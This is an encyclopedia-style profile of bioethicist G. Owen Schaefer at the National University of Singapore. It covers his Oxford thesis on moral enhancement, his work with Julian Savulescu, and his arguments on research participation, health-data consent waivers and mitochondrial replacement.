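# G. Owen Schaefer: Career and Work of a Bioethicist at the National University of Singapore

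## Who is G. Owen Schaefer, and how did he come to work in Singapore?

G. Owen Schaefer is a philosopher who specialises in bioethics, the study of moral questions in medical care, medical research and the life sciences. He has worked at the Centre for Biomedical Ethics of the National University of Singapore (NUS) for about a decade and has been an Assistant Professor there since 2020. The centre's *People* page, which includes a professor who joined in November 2026, still lists him under that title. The centre is part of the university's medical school, so his colleagues include doctors and lawyers as well as other philosophers.

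Schaefer's main interest is the ethics of developing new biomedical technologies, according to NUS Medicine's profile, *Dr. G. Owen Schaefer*. The profile lists gene editing, precision medicine, assisted reproduction, research ethics, big data, AI, human enhancement, vaccine allocation and laboratory-grown meat among the topics he has written about. An older biography, SingHealth Academy's *Asst Prof Owen Schaefer*, has the same list word for word except that it leaves out AI, so AI is the newest topic on the list. His work on research ethics goes back furthest, to before he had a graduate degree.

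### Princeton, the NIH and Oxford

Schaefer took his BA at Princeton in 2008. From 2008 to 2010, according to his author profile at The Conversation, he was a pre-doctoral fellow in the Department of Bioethics at the Clinical Center, the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The department's ethicists work close to people who are taking part in trials, and the earliest papers on Schaefer's list fit that setting. "The Obligation to Participate in Biomedical Research," published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2009, is about whether people ought to join studies. "The Right to Withdraw from Research," published in the *Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal* in 2010, is about whether participants may leave them.

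He then went to Oxford, where he finished the BPhil in 2012 and the DPhil, Oxford's PhD, in 2014. The BPhil is a graduate degree in philosophy that many students take before a doctorate. He began it at St Cross College and later moved to Lincoln College. The moral philosopher Roger Crisp supervised both his theses.

In his doctoral thesis, *Moral Enhancement and Moral Disagreement*, Schaefer (2014) argues that anyone who wants to make other people morally better should help them reason well and act on their own judgments, rather than try to instil particular moral views. Its acknowledgments are the best record of his Oxford years. The Clarendon Fund, an Oxford scholarship scheme, funded him. He spent time at Duke University in North Carolina, though he gives no dates. He also presented parts of the argument at conferences in 2012 and 2013, including one on enhancement.

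Guy Kahane and Ingmar Persson examined the thesis, which criticises a view that Persson had helped put forward. In 2008 Persson and Julian Savulescu, a medically trained Australian philosopher who held Oxford's chair in practical ethics, had described moral enhancement as strengthening people's altruism and sense of justice. Schaefer rejects that description in his first chapter because he thinks it assumes an answer to the disputed question of what being moral consists in. He prefers a definition that leaves the question open. Savulescu and Tom Douglas were among those who commented on excerpts of the thesis. Schaefer calls Douglas's work on moral enhancement ground-breaking, and he adopts and widens Douglas's definition.

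### The Uehiro Centre

Schaefer's intellectual circle was roughly that of the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, but his degree was not from the centre. The centre was a research group in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Savulescu founded it in 2003 and led it until 2022. Practical ethics applies moral philosophy to choices that people and governments actually face, such as whether to allow a new treatment or who should get it first.

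Schaefer received his doctorate from the Faculty of Philosophy, and his tie to the Uehiro Centre was informal. In his thesis, he thanks the centre for office space, a collegial atmosphere and casual work that helped him make ends meet. He also wrote for its blog, *Practical Ethics in the News*. When he and Savulescu published a joint article in February 2014, a few months before he submitted the thesis, the centre was the only address on it.

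That article, *The Ethics of Producing In Vitro Meat* (Schaefer and Savulescu 2014), is about meat grown from animal cells without the need to raise and slaughter an animal, a topic unrelated to moral enhancement. The case for such meat is fairly obvious to anyone worried about farming's effects on animals and the environment, so the paper focuses on three objections: that it shows disrespect for nature or for animals, that it would reduce the number of happy animals because farmers would no longer breed them, and that it could lead to cannibalism. Schaefer and Savulescu see some appeal in each objection but think all three can be overcome. They conclude that producing the meat is generally permissible and worth promoting, especially for ethical vegetarians.

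He seems to have meant it. In the Blog of the APA's *APA Member Interview* (2018), from a series introducing members of the American Philosophical Association, he was asked which technology he wished humanity could discover immediately. He named safe, tasty and affordable meat of this kind, adding that he loved the taste of meat and was a pescatarian, which he called a moral compromise.

After the doctorate, Schaefer stayed in Oxford as a postdoctoral research associate at the Oxford Centre for Neuroethics from 2014 to 2015. Neuroethics covers moral questions about the brain sciences, including drugs or devices that might change how people think and behave. The post suited Schaefer, whose thesis was partly about biological means of improving character.

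### The move to Singapore

The NUS Centre for Biomedical Ethics was still fairly new when Schaefer arrived. The medical school set it up in September 2006 with a gift from the Chen Su Lan Trust. The centre says it studies the ethical and legal sides of healthcare and biomedical science, with a particular interest in Singapore and Asia.

Schaefer joined the NUS centre as a research fellow. His Oxford post ended in 2015, and an article published by April 2016 lists him at the NUS centre, so he moved in 2015 or early 2016. The article, *Procedural Moral Enhancement* (Schaefer and Savulescu, 2016), written with Savulescu of the Uehiro Centre, proposes ways to make the moral judgments of judges, officials and ethics committee members more reliable.

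Schaefer and Savulescu now work in the same building, but Schaefer moved to Singapore first. NUS announced Savulescu's appointment on 1 August 2022, in NUS Medicine's *Renowned ethicist to head NUS Centre for Biomedical Ethics* (2022), with a start date of 28 August. Schaefer had been in Singapore for more than six years by then. Savulescu may or may not have recommended him in 2015; the public record of Schaefer's career gives dates and titles for the move but no reasons.

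The job changed what he worked on. In 2016 he coordinated a project on ethics policy in precision genomics, which NUS paid for from a seed fund. In precision medicine, doctors try to fit treatment to the individual patient, often using the patient's genes, and this depends on collecting health data about very large numbers of people. By April 2018 he had become a Research Assistant Professor, and he told the Blog of the APA that he was working on big data. He thought the traditional safeguards, consent and anonymisation, were no longer enough. He wanted to know how to ensure that research without consent was in the public's interest, and since that depends partly on what the public cares about, he was doing much more empirical research than before.

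In the same interview, he gave his fullest public account of what philosophers contribute to this line of work. Philosophy, he said, can "cut through the dross to reveal the essence of a problem." He added, more modestly, that just clarifying what is at stake, or what a policy logically commits people to, can be useful in practice. He also said that he is a Christian, and that his faith is the main reason he is a moral realist (someone who holds that there are moral facts, whatever anyone believes) and makes him sceptical about free will. He nonetheless works from a mostly secular perspective, because he thinks arguments on public questions should rest on reasons accessible to everyone.

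### Ethics support, and the data work

Schaefer spent much of his first five years at NUS on work closer to public service than to academic philosophy. The university's Centre for Biomedical Ethics runs two support programmes. CENTRES (Clinical Ethics Network + Research Ethics Support) deals with ethical problems in patient care and research, and Schaefer ran its blog. The other, SHAPES, is funded by a research council under Singapore's Ministry of Health. Its audience, according to the centre's *Science, Health and Policy-relevant Ethics in Singapore (SHAPES)*, includes clinician-scientists, policymakers, the public and members of institutional review boards, the committees that decide whether a study on human beings may go ahead.

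In 2018 SHAPES convened an international working group to write an ethical framework for people who make decisions about big data in health. The *Asian Bioethics Review* published the framework in 2019 with twelve authors, including Vicki Xafis as first author, Schaefer as second, and Angela Ballantyne, a bioethicist now at the University of Otago in New Zealand. Schaefer and Ballantyne also co-authored a 2020 paper on sharing health data for precision medicine in Singapore, with Tamra Lysaght as first author. In January 2021 Schaefer and Ballantyne helped run workshops that taught people to apply the framework to cases.

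Through the programme, he also did the empirical work he had talked about in 2018. He, Markus Labude and others surveyed biomedical researchers and support staff in Singapore about what review boards do and should do. The paper was published on 31 December 2020, and he and other co-authors attended the webinar where SHAPES presented the findings in February 2021.

By then he had formally left the team. The September and October 2020 issue of the NUS Centre for Biomedical Ethics' *SHAPES Newsletter* (2020) includes a farewell to him as a valued colleague and notes that he remains at the centre. The timing fits his promotion to Assistant Professor, also in 2020. He still took part in a SHAPES webinar in July 2022, as both a panellist and a facilitator. It covered taking consent and gathering data remotely, a practice that had spread with COVID-19. Anantharaman Muralidharan, now a research fellow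 at the centre, was also a facilitator.

### Working under Savulescu

Savulescu, Schaefer's former co-author, arrived the following month as director of Schaefer's centre. The balance between them had changed a good deal by then. In 2014 Schaefer was a doctoral student writing with Savulescu, who ran the place that lent him a desk. In 2016 they wrote from different continents, Schaefer as a research fellow and Savulescu as an Oxford professor. From 2022 Savulescu was the senior of the two and in charge, but Schaefer already knew the institution, the local researchers and the review boards.

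Savulescu said on his appointment that he aimed to make the NUS centre the leading one in Asia "and thus in the world." Daily Nous, a news site for academic philosophers, reported in *Savulescu from Oxford to NUS* that he was keeping the Uehiro chair at Oxford on reduced hours, and his CV, NUS Medicine's *Professor Julian Savulescu* (2025), still listed him in it three years later. Roger Crisp took over the Uehiro Centre in Oxford. From 2022, Schaefer's old supervisor and his old co-author therefore each led one of the two centres.

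The two institutions have grown closer since. The Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics announced Crisp's appointment in *Welcome to our new Director*, where it said it looked forward to a close relationship with the NUS centre. Brian Earp, an associate professor at NUS, now directs a joint Oxford-NUS Centre for Neuroethics and Society, and Savulescu and Crisp together supervise a doctoral student in Singapore. Schaefer had moved from Oxford to Singapore before these links existed. Savulescu's title has also changed. As of late 2026, he is Head of the NUS centre, and Sumytra Menon, a legal scholar, is its Director.

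Schaefer and Savulescu, who published papers as a pair in 2014 and 2016, now work together on funded projects with larger teams. One is *CREPSING* ("Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice in Singapore"), a project of the NUS Centre for Biomedical Ethics that runs from November 2024 to October 2029 on a Ministry of Education grant of almost $3.87 million. Savulescu is the principal investigator, Schaefer is one of five co-investigators, and Ballantyne is an outside collaborator. Reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls, involves adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases against each other until they fit. The collective version includes the public's judgments as well as the philosopher's own.

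A sister programme, CREST-SG, applies the approach to policy on healthy ageing, precision medicine, pandemics and artificial intelligence. In an April 2026 job advertisement, the National University of Singapore (2026) describes it as a major national programme under Savulescu and Menon and names Schaefer as one of three co-principal investigators.

He has also begun to appear as last author, a position biomedical journals usually reserve for the person who oversaw the work. The NUS Centre for Biomedical Ethics' *Staff Publications* list includes a 2025 *npj Genomic Medicine* article on genetic discrimination, with Shizuko Takahashi, a research fellow at the centre, as first author and Schaefer as last. He still does philosophy as well. PhilEvents lists his talk at the *NUS Philosophical Bioethics Workshop*, a meeting for philosophers in the field, as "Beneficentrism in Bioethics". Beneficentrism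 is the view that promoting the general welfare should be among a person's central aims.

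## How does he think people can be made morally better?

In his 2014 thesis, Schaefer argues that people who want to make others morally better should help them reason well and act on their own judgments. *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement* (2015) is a shorter journal version of the argument.

### What counts as moral enhancement

Schaefer started from Tom Douglas's definition of moral enhancement as giving someone morally better motives. Douglas defined a motive as a mental state that makes a person act unless another motive prevents it. Schaefer thought this definition of moral enhancement was too narrow. A woman might be so depressed that almost none of her beliefs move her to act. If she holds extremely racist beliefs, she may treat people exactly as she would without them, but on some moral theories it would still be better if she didn't hold them. A utilitarian, who judges actions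 by how much good they do, may want a rich person to give vast sums to effective charities and not care what that person thinks or feels.

Schaefer defines moral enhancement as a moral improvement in someone's features, and he concentrates on beliefs, motives and actions. The definition is broad enough that it might cover imprisonment. It does not specify what counts as better, because the rest of his argument is about what to do when people disagree about that.

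He then divides enhancements into direct and indirect ones. A direct enhancement aims to bring someone's beliefs, motives or actions into line with what the enhancer thinks is right, for example by instilling the belief that murder is wrong. An indirect enhancement aims to make someone more reliable at reaching and acting on correct moral views, whatever those turn out to be, for example by teaching them to notice contradictions in their own beliefs.

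Schaefer distinguishes direct from indirect moral enhancement by the enhancer's aim rather than the method. A drug that sharpens reasoning can be an indirect enhancement. But if an enhancer trains people to reason in a certain way because people who reason that way tend to become altruistic, he considers the enhancement direct, because the enhancer chose the conclusion first and then the reasoning.

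### The case he takes from Mill

Schaefer objects to direct moral enhancement on a large scale, but not to a few people changing themselves. Even programmes that aren't compulsory can worry him, since moral instruction in schools, subsidies and propaganda can all push a population towards one view. He doesn't object to ordinary argument, because it leaves the listener to decide.

Schaefer takes his objections from *On Liberty*, in which John Stuart Mill defended free opinion against censorship and religious persecution. Schaefer uses Mill's arguments without relying on Mill's utilitarianism.

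Schaefer first argues that anyone who wants to morally enhance the public must already think that people often get morality wrong, and that this applies to the enhancers too. Governments act on fallible views all the time, but Mill distinguished acting on an opinion that others remain free to contest from stopping them contesting it. Dissent is how a society finds its mistakes. Schaefer adds that a programme that spreads one set of moral ideas must make rival ideas less common, which amounts to suppressing dissent even without censorship.

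A natural reply is to choose uncontroversial targets, such as reducing racism and violent aggression, which Douglas had suggested. Schaefer answers that the agreement disappears once the enhancer has to specify what justice requires, how much altruism is enough, or when violence is justified. This answer seems stronger for justice than for aggression, because a drug could calm violent rages without anyone having to settle when violence is justified.

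Mill also thought people should reach their opinions by reasoning, not by deferring to authority. Schaefer agrees, and he cites Socrates on the unexamined life. He thinks deliberating about a moral question has value apart from the answer, and that people rarely deliberate about things everyone around them agrees on. Staged debates, with one side pretending to hold the rejected view, wouldn't help much, because people can't reason sincerely unless they take seriously the possibility that they are wrong.

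The remaining argument is about individuality. Mill said that people who merely conform are like steam engines, which have no will of their own. Schaefer worries that direct enhancement replaces a person's will with the enhancer's. He thinks biological methods are especially bad in this respect. A person can ignore an argument or be punished without changing their mind, but a drug acts on the brain before the person has any say.

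Schaefer uses two cases to answer the objection that genes and upbringing shape everybody's views anyway. In the first, Alex punches Ben because she dislikes him, and in the second, she does so because Carlos is controlling her mind with a device. Outside causes are at work in both cases, but Alex seems much less responsible in the second. If so, it matters whether a person's action results from another agent's will.

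### Persson and Savulescu's emergency

Persson and Savulescu made the best-known proposal for large-scale direct enhancement. They argued from 2008 onwards that advances in knowledge have given people enormous destructive power, with dangers such as nuclear war and environmental ruin, and that people's moral dispositions aren't good enough to make that power safe. They therefore wanted research into biological ways of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice.

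Earp, Douglas and Savulescu describe some possible moral enhancers in *Moral neuroenhancement*. The hormone oxytocin might increase trust and generosity, and changing serotonin levels might reduce aggression, though the evidence is mixed. They also point out that Persson and Savulescu mainly argued for developing such technologies, which leaves open whether anyone should use them.

Schaefer draws on Mill to answer the argument that a morally stagnant society is better than no society. People have often claimed that a society needs uniformity to survive. The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, a wise man by most accounts, persecuted Christians because he thought society needed a shared doctrine to hold together. But a society that can't correct its morals may fail to avoid the next catastrophe.

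This is probably the weakest part of his case, because nobody can reverse extinction the way later Romans could reverse Marcus Aurelius's policy. Schaefer more or less grants this when he says his objections may not be decisive if humanity's survival really depends on such a programme. He asks its supporters to limit the damage to dissent as far as they can.

### What he would do instead

In the thesis, Schaefer names several parts of reasoning worth improving: logic, knowledge of relevant facts, a clear grasp of moral concepts, critical analysis and the avoidance of bias. His example for logic is someone who believes that all corrupt politicians deserve punishment however mild the corruption, that a favourite politician is mildly corrupt, and that this politician doesn't deserve punishment. Logic shows that these beliefs can't all be true, but not which one to give up.

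He counts a judgment as biased when it relies on something irrelevant by the person's own standards. This keeps him neutral about morality, but he admits that a racist who sincerely thinks race matters morally isn't biased on this definition. Schaefer thinks such people are fairly rare and that most racism today consists of people failing to live up to standards they accept.

Good judgment doesn't help much if people don't act on it, so he also wants to reduce akrasia, or weakness of will. His standard example is someone who recognises a duty to give a lot of money to charity but keeps the money anyway. One remedy is to strengthen the will in general, and treatments for addiction and poor impulse control already do some of this. Another is to let people alter their own unruly desires if they choose. He therefore accepts some direct enhancement, provided that people do it to themselves.

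Schaefer thinks people can be made morally better mostly without new technology. He counts ordinary education, including lessons that have nothing to do with morality, among the best moral enhancers available. He thinks moral education in public schools should teach pupils how to think about moral questions without insisting on particular answers. He thinks parents may be more dogmatic, partly because a state that merely lets families teach different things isn't reducing disagreement.

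One awkward consequence is that if graduates of a reasoning programme start stealing, the enhancer can't call the programme a failure for that reason, because she would be judging it by her own moral views. She can only test whether people reason better. Schaefer mostly accepts this, since the enhancer may be the one who is mistaken.

Schaefer considers an emergency exception that would let the enhancer adjust the programme if its results looked immensely bad. The people concerned must have agreed beforehand that such results would be worse, and she must still be able to justify most of the programme without pointing to its results. He tests the exception on a society that accepts slavery. If an enhancer there finds that better reasoning leads people to abolitionism, which she and everyone else consider abhorrent, the exception lets her tamper with the programme to prevent it. Schaefer thinks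 later generations would probably still reason their way to abolition, but more slowly. He ultimately doubts that the exception is worth having.

### Can good reasoning lead to bad ends?

All of this depends on the claim that better reasoning tends to produce better morals. But a person can reason flawlessly from bad premises, which Schaefer himself raises as the problem of "garbage in, garbage out".

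His defence is what he calls moral optimism, the view that people's basic moral intuitions, the ones they haven't inferred from anything else, are more likely to be right than wrong. If so, people who find a contradiction in their views and give up one of the conflicting intuitions will usually give up the mistaken one.

Schaefer argues for moral optimism in two steps. First, anyone who holds a moral view has had to choose between conflicting intuitions, and can't be confident in the view without trusting those choices. Second, nobody has a good general reason to think that their own intuitions are more reliable than other people's. He concludes that anyone who trusts their own intuitions should trust everyone's.

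This argument establishes less than he needs, because it shows only what people with confident moral views are committed to believing, and they could all be wrong. Someone who suspects that upbringing and self-interest distort everybody's intuitions could accept the argument and become less confident about morality. Schaefer acknowledges that he doesn't explain why intuitions would be reliable.

Schaefer's fallback argument is that resolving a contradiction removes at least one combination of beliefs that had to be false, even if people choose between conflicting intuitions no better than chance. The gain is small, and he concedes in a footnote that it wouldn't improve anyone's actions. If intuitions are mostly wrong, reasoning from them spreads the errors to other beliefs.

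The psychologist Jonathan Haidt poses a different problem, since he thinks moral reasoning mostly rationalises what people already feel. Schaefer replies that Haidt relies on logic and evidence to make this case, so he can't dismiss them. That is a fair reply, but people who reason well about psychology experiments may still reason badly about whether they have behaved decently.

Huckleberry Finn is the famous counterexample to the idea that overcoming akrasia, or weakness of will, makes people act better. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed the case in 1974. Huck believes that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery. When the moment comes he can't do it and blames his own weakness, but with a stronger will he would have turned Jim in.

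Schaefer says the Huck case is striking because it is unusual, and that weakness of will more often stops people from being as generous or honest as they think they should be. He also argues that a considered judgment takes more into account than an impulse does, and can weigh the impulse itself. Both points are reasonable. But he also says the Huck case should be ruled out because it assumes that helping Jim was right, and an indirect enhancer isn't supposed to assume such things. That would also rule out his charity example, which assumes that giving is right, so his argument has to rest on the claim that considered judgments take more into account.

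Earp and colleagues mention the real case of Heinrich Himmler, whose moral beliefs were firm and false, so the weaker his will, the better. They agree with Schaefer that reducing akrasia is usually good, and a single exception doesn't refute that. However, nobody has measured how often stronger wills lead to better conduct, and Schaefer says it is unclear how one could determine what ratio would be good enough. Frequency may also be the wrong measure, because a single Himmler with a stronger will could do more harm than a great many slightly more generous donors could make up for.

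Other people know what they morally ought to do but rank it below something else. In the thesis, Jane weighs donating to charity against buying a painting she would like, and decides that, all things considered, she should buy the painting. Schaefer says that if she is right, helping her stick to that decision is a moral improvement, because a person can be too moral. This stretches the meaning of "moral" a long way, and it gives little support for helping Jane if she is wrong.

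### The procedural version, with Savulescu

Schaefer next developed this idea with Savulescu, although he had been criticising Savulescu's programme. They had already written together on other topics. In their 2016 paper, they thank participants in a 2014 workshop on moral bioenhancement, so the joint work was under way around the time of the thesis. They avoid their disagreement there by calling for research into biological ways of improving moral reasoning and taking no position on whether to strengthen altruism as well.

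They start from a 1951 paper by John Rawls, the American political philosopher. Rawls wanted to identify "competent judges" of moral questions by their abilities and not by their opinions. Schaefer and Savulescu adapt his criteria into six capacities:

- logical competence, which includes drawing valid inferences and spotting contradictions
- conceptual understanding, or a clear grasp of what a moral idea means and where it applies
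- empirical competence, or knowing and assessing the relevant facts
- openness to changing one's mind for good reasons
- empathetic understanding of what other people are going through
- avoidance of bias

Rawls had asked for the kind of intelligence that tests measure. Schaefer and Savulescu drop this requirement because some of those abilities, such as skill at mathematics, have no clear connection with moral reasoning. They also replace Rawls's requirement of sympathy with one of empathy. Sympathy includes a wish to relieve suffering, which is already a moral commitment, whereas empathy is a matter of understanding. For example, someone who weighs torture against the prevention of terrorism needs some idea of how bad torture is. They now mention akrasia (weakness of will) only in a footnote, because the paper is about judgment rather than action.

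The longer list gives them a better answer to the Huck Finn problem. They accept that more logic alone might have led Huck to turn Jim in. But the morality he grew up with rested partly on false claims about race, which better factual knowledge would undermine, and more empathy would have made him take full account of what slavery would do to Jim. Better reasoning can therefore correct bad premises, though how much this helps in practice is an empirical question.

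Schaefer and Savulescu suggest adding the six capacities to the criteria for choosing jurors and ethics committee members. They also suggest more logic and bias-awareness classes in schools, and perhaps empathy training. Schaefer ends his thesis abstract by suggesting that making people better philosophers may be one of the best ways to make them morally better, though he and Savulescu add that philosophers' training does not make them better people. *Better Minds, Better Morals* (Schaefer and Savulescu, 2017) turns the theory into a practical guide to making better decisions in personal and professional life.

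### Criticism from friends

Earp, Douglas and Savulescu are friendly critics of Schaefer. Their handbook chapter, *Moral Neuroenhancement* (2017), quotes him in its opening paragraph, and they agree that helping people reason better is uncontroversial if the means are acceptable.

Earp and colleagues are less convinced that direct enhancement is so bad. Parents and teachers already instil particular values in children, often without giving reasons first, and they think Schaefer needs to show why direct enhancement would be worse. They add that making it voluntary might deal with the problem. Schaefer had already answered part of this in his 2015 article, where he also objects to dogmatic public schooling and allows voluntary self-enhancement. The remaining dispute is whether changing someone's brain chemistry is much worse than drilling a child. Schaefer thinks it can be, because the person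 has less control over it, but he admits that the difference isn't absolute.

Earp and his co-authors also take a slightly different position. They doubt that simply increasing a trait such as empathy would make people better, since empathy can lead people to help one identifiable child and neglect a larger number of anonymous ones. They would rather improve people's ability to tell when empathy is appropriate and to feel or restrain it accordingly. They think a drug might help if people used it alongside ordinary moral learning and could reflect critically on any insights it seemed to give them.

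### Autonomy and AI

Schaefer had used reasoning in a similar way in an earlier paper about autonomy, roughly a person's capacity to govern his or her own life. Critics of human enhancement, including the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, have argued that it violates the autonomy of the people enhanced. Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu (2014), in *Autonomy and enhancement*, reply that autonomy itself can be enhanced. Philosophers disagree about what autonomy is, but many mainstream accounts give a role to reasoning ability. Cognitive enhancement that improves reasoning should therefore increase autonomy, and people who care about autonomy have a reason to welcome it. They claim only that reasoning contributes significantly to autonomy, not that the two are the same. Lewis (2021), in *Autonomy and the limits of cognitive enhancement*, takes up this difference by separating the capacity for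 autonomy from its exercise and achievement, since a person may reason very well and still not be in a position to run his or her own life.

Other philosophers have brought Schaefer's worry about bypassed reasoning into the debate on AI as a moral adviser. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement When We Could have a Socrates?*, a 2021 article, cites him in arguing against altering people's moral emotions biologically, on the grounds that such methods make people passive recipients even if they consent. Schaefer's own 2015 article covers schooling, propaganda and biomedical interventions but not AI. His definition would still apply to an AI tutor. The tutor would be an indirect enhancement if its makers meant it to help users find flaws in their own arguments, and a direct one if they meant it to leave users with approved opinions, even if it used Socratic questioning.

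## What has he argued about research, health data and reproduction?

Schaefer has argued that people have a duty to take part in medical studies, although in his work on moral enhancement he wants people to work out their duties for themselves. He first made the case for this duty in 2009, during his NIH fellowship, and his later work on health data builds on it.

### The duty to take part in research

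Schaefer argues in *The Obligation to Participate in Biomedical Research* that refusing to join a study is wrong unless one has a good reason. Most people instead think of joining as like giving blood, which is good to do but not wrong to refuse. He wrote the paper with Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician, and Alan Wertheimer, a political philosopher, who were his colleagues in the NIH's bioethics department. They give the example of John, who has a chronic condition and a treatment that partly works. His doctor tells him about a trial comparing it with a new therapy. If John joins, chance will decide which treatment he gets, and he will need extra blood tests and MRI scans.

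They reject two older arguments for a duty to take part in medical research. The first is that people must do whatever good they can, which would also oblige them to give away much of their money and to join dangerous trials if society stood to gain enough. The second is that people who use medicine without joining studies are free riders. But a free rider adds to the burden on others. If a man won't help pay for a speed bump, for example, the neighbours who build it must each pay more. Joining a trial wouldn't reduce the burden on the people already in one.

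Their own argument is that medical knowledge is a public good in the economist's sense. One person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else, and keeping people from using it is impractical. Societies tend to get too little of such goods because people benefit whether or not they contribute. John has benefited from a century of research that needed participants as well as scientists, so he should do his fair share. They compare him to Daniel, whose car needs a new catalytic converter. Replacing it won't lower anybody else's costs, but Daniel has enjoyed the cleaner air and should help keep it clean.

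Other considerations can outweigh the duty. A heavy burden or a sincere religious objection would excuse John, and he needn't join every trial, just as an academic needn't review every manuscript a journal sends. The paper gives no formula for a fair share.

Schaefer and his co-authors argue that a duty to take part in research need not make consent less voluntary, because a person can have a duty that no one else has the right to enforce. If Robert has often lent Samantha his tools, she ought to lend him hers when he asks, but he may not take them without her permission. Researchers must therefore get informed consent, and participants may leave a study without penalty, even if leaving is wrong. Schaefer and his co-authors do want to change the default attitude toward taking part. They think advertisements that call participants "everyday heroes" should instead tell people to do their part,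 and that doctors should recruit patients more actively.

This protects consent better in theory than in the clinic. Patients depend on their doctors, so they find it harder to refuse a trial when their doctor describes taking part as a duty. Schaefer and his co-authors admit that patients might fear losing their doctor's support if they refuse. Advertisements seem much safer than personal appeals.

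Critics also ask why research should have a special claim on people. *Inclusion of Residual Tissue in Biobanks*, on storing leftover tissue for research, includes the objection that people can help others in many other ways, such as giving money for food. Schaefer and colleagues answer that giving a fortune to charity doesn't excuse anyone from recycling. But this assumes that joining a study is like recycling rather than charity, which the critics dispute. Their better point is that research lacks participants more than it lacks money. They cite an estimate that if 10% of cancer patients joined trials instead of 5%, a typical study would take about one year instead of four.

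The duty also depends on researchers producing knowledge that people can use. In the Center for Genetics and Society's *Moral Obligations For Thee But Not For Me?*, a critic says the supposed obligation presumes a perfect world, and points to researchers with company funding who paid little attention to a possible cancer risk. Schaefer and his co-authors had conceded that unpublished results aren't a public good. They were less concerned about patents, because patents expire and everyone can learn what a drug does in the meantime. Schaefer later took a stricter position on both unpublished results and patents.

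### Using health data without asking

A hospital record can be useful for research years after a doctor wrote it. Researchers can usually get anonymised records, but they may need identifiable ones to link databases or find errors. For those, they must usually get the patients' consent unless a review board waives that requirement. Boards often grant a waiver only if asking would be impractical, the risk is minimal and the study addresses an important question.

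Ballantyne and Schaefer (2018), in *Consent and the ethical duty to participate in health data research*, propose dropping the impracticality condition. They think that people have a duty to share health data, and that this duty, unlike the duty to join a trial, is one that governments may enforce. Researchers could then use identifiable data without fresh consent, even if asking would be easy, under these conditions:

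- The data come from the public health system, and the study only analyses existing records.
- Researchers keep the data secure, remove identifying details as far as possible and face penalties for breaches of privacy.
- A review board finds that the study is scientifically sound and serves the public good.
- The sponsor can't censor the results, and nobody patents or commercialises them.
- The public can look up which studies a board has approved.

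The change would matter most for small and medium-sized studies, because projects with millions of records already pass the impracticality test. A team with a few thousand records might otherwise have to spend a lot of time and money tracking patients down.

Ballantyne and Schaefer defend treating trials and data differently by pointing out that analysing a record doesn't touch anyone's body or change the course of their life. But borrowing Samantha's tools doesn't touch her body either, and in 2009 Schaefer thought Robert had to ask. The new proposal therefore depends on their other argument, that the public has a claim on these data. Taxpayers fund the staff who collect them and the systems that store them, and researchers can use the records to answer questions that matter to everyone. On this view, Samantha's tools already partly belong to Robert. A patient might reply that paying for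 a doctor's notes doesn't give the public a claim on what the patient said in confidence.

Ballantyne and Schaefer also consider the objection that some people get much less from medicine than others. They answer that nearly everyone benefits from clean water and vaccines, and that people who receive more care generally leave more data behind. They add that if disadvantaged groups withhold their records, health policy will fit them even worse.

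Ballantyne and Schaefer think the most serious obstacle to using health data without individual consent is a lack of public trust. The British government's care.data scheme was meant to give researchers more access to clinical records, but the government shelved it after a public backlash. Ballantyne and Schaefer therefore want legislation and open debate, because they think broad public support is needed to make up for the lack of individual consent. This is sensible, but it doesn't do much for a patient in the minority who objects. Such a patient might tell the doctor less, which would harm both the patient's care and the data.

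Under Singapore's 2015 research law, a board can waive consent only if the research contributes to the "greater public good", but boards may have little guidance on what that means. In *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers* (2020), Schaefer, Laurie and colleagues propose that a study is in the public interest if people can expect it to substantially advance the health-related interests of a group that society cares about, or ought to. The group can be small, such as people with a rare disease. The phrase "ought to" includes groups that the majority neglects, such as the Roma in Europe.

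A board can't tell from the definition where to draw the line, and researchers have an incentive to exaggerate their study's usefulness. Schaefer and colleagues suggest that boards consider things that are easier to check, such as whether a study addresses an official health priority and whether its results will be free to read. Freedom from patents is also on the list, but now only as a point in a study's favour, because some valuable research can't get funding without patents. They also want full boards with lay members to decide the early cases, so that the decisions don't depend on one or two people's idiosyncratic values. A British scheme sends identical applications to several committees and compares their answers. The committees still disagree a lot, though less than they used to.

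Schaefer has since applied the public interest test to de-identified data, which researchers can often use without consent. Smedinga, Ballantyne and Schaefer argue in *Why de-identified data sharing for research should be in the public interest* that national data platforms should require the test for such data, even though the law may not. One reason is that a study can stigmatise a whole group without identifying anyone in it.

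### Children with DNA from three people

Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and children inherit them from their mothers. Defects in them affect about 1 in 5,000 births and can cause seizures, hearing loss and brain deterioration. In the version of mitochondrial replacement used in Newcastle, doctors fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg with the father's sperm. They then replace the nuclear DNA in the donor's egg with the parents', so the child gets 99.9% of its DNA from the parents and 0.1% from the donor's healthy mitochondria.

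In *Genetic Affinity and the Right to ‘Three-parent IVF’*, Schaefer and Labude (2017) argue that a blanket ban on mitochondrial replacement may violate the rights of women who carry mitochondrial diseases. They begin with *ACB v Thomson Medical*, a Singapore case in which a fertility clinic used a stranger's sperm instead of the husband's. The country's highest court awarded the couple compensation for the loss of "genetic affinity", their biological tie to the child. Schaefer and Labude then apply a common account of rights, which holds that a right protects an interest that is important enough to the person who has it. For some people, genetic ties are part of who they are or of what their religion asks of them. Without mitochondrial replacement, a woman with faulty mitochondria must either risk having a sick child or give up on having one who is genetically hers.

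The court recognised an interest rather than a right, in a case against a clinic that had made a terrible mistake. Whether that interest could support a claim against the state depends on how much genetic ties matter, and some philosophers think wanting them is a mere preference. Progress Educational Trust's commentary *Is genetic relatedness worth the risks and costs of mitochondrial replacement* addresses this problem. Adoption or a donor's egg would also avoid passing on mitochondrial disease, so the added value of the procedure is the mother's genetic tie to the child.

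Another objection is that a right to genetic affinity devalues adoption. Schaefer and Labude reply that they are defending a right against interference, which doesn't imply that everyone should use it. Similarly, letting patients refuse a treatment doesn't devalue the treatment. This reply seems right about the law, though adoptive families may still feel that the right devalues adoption.

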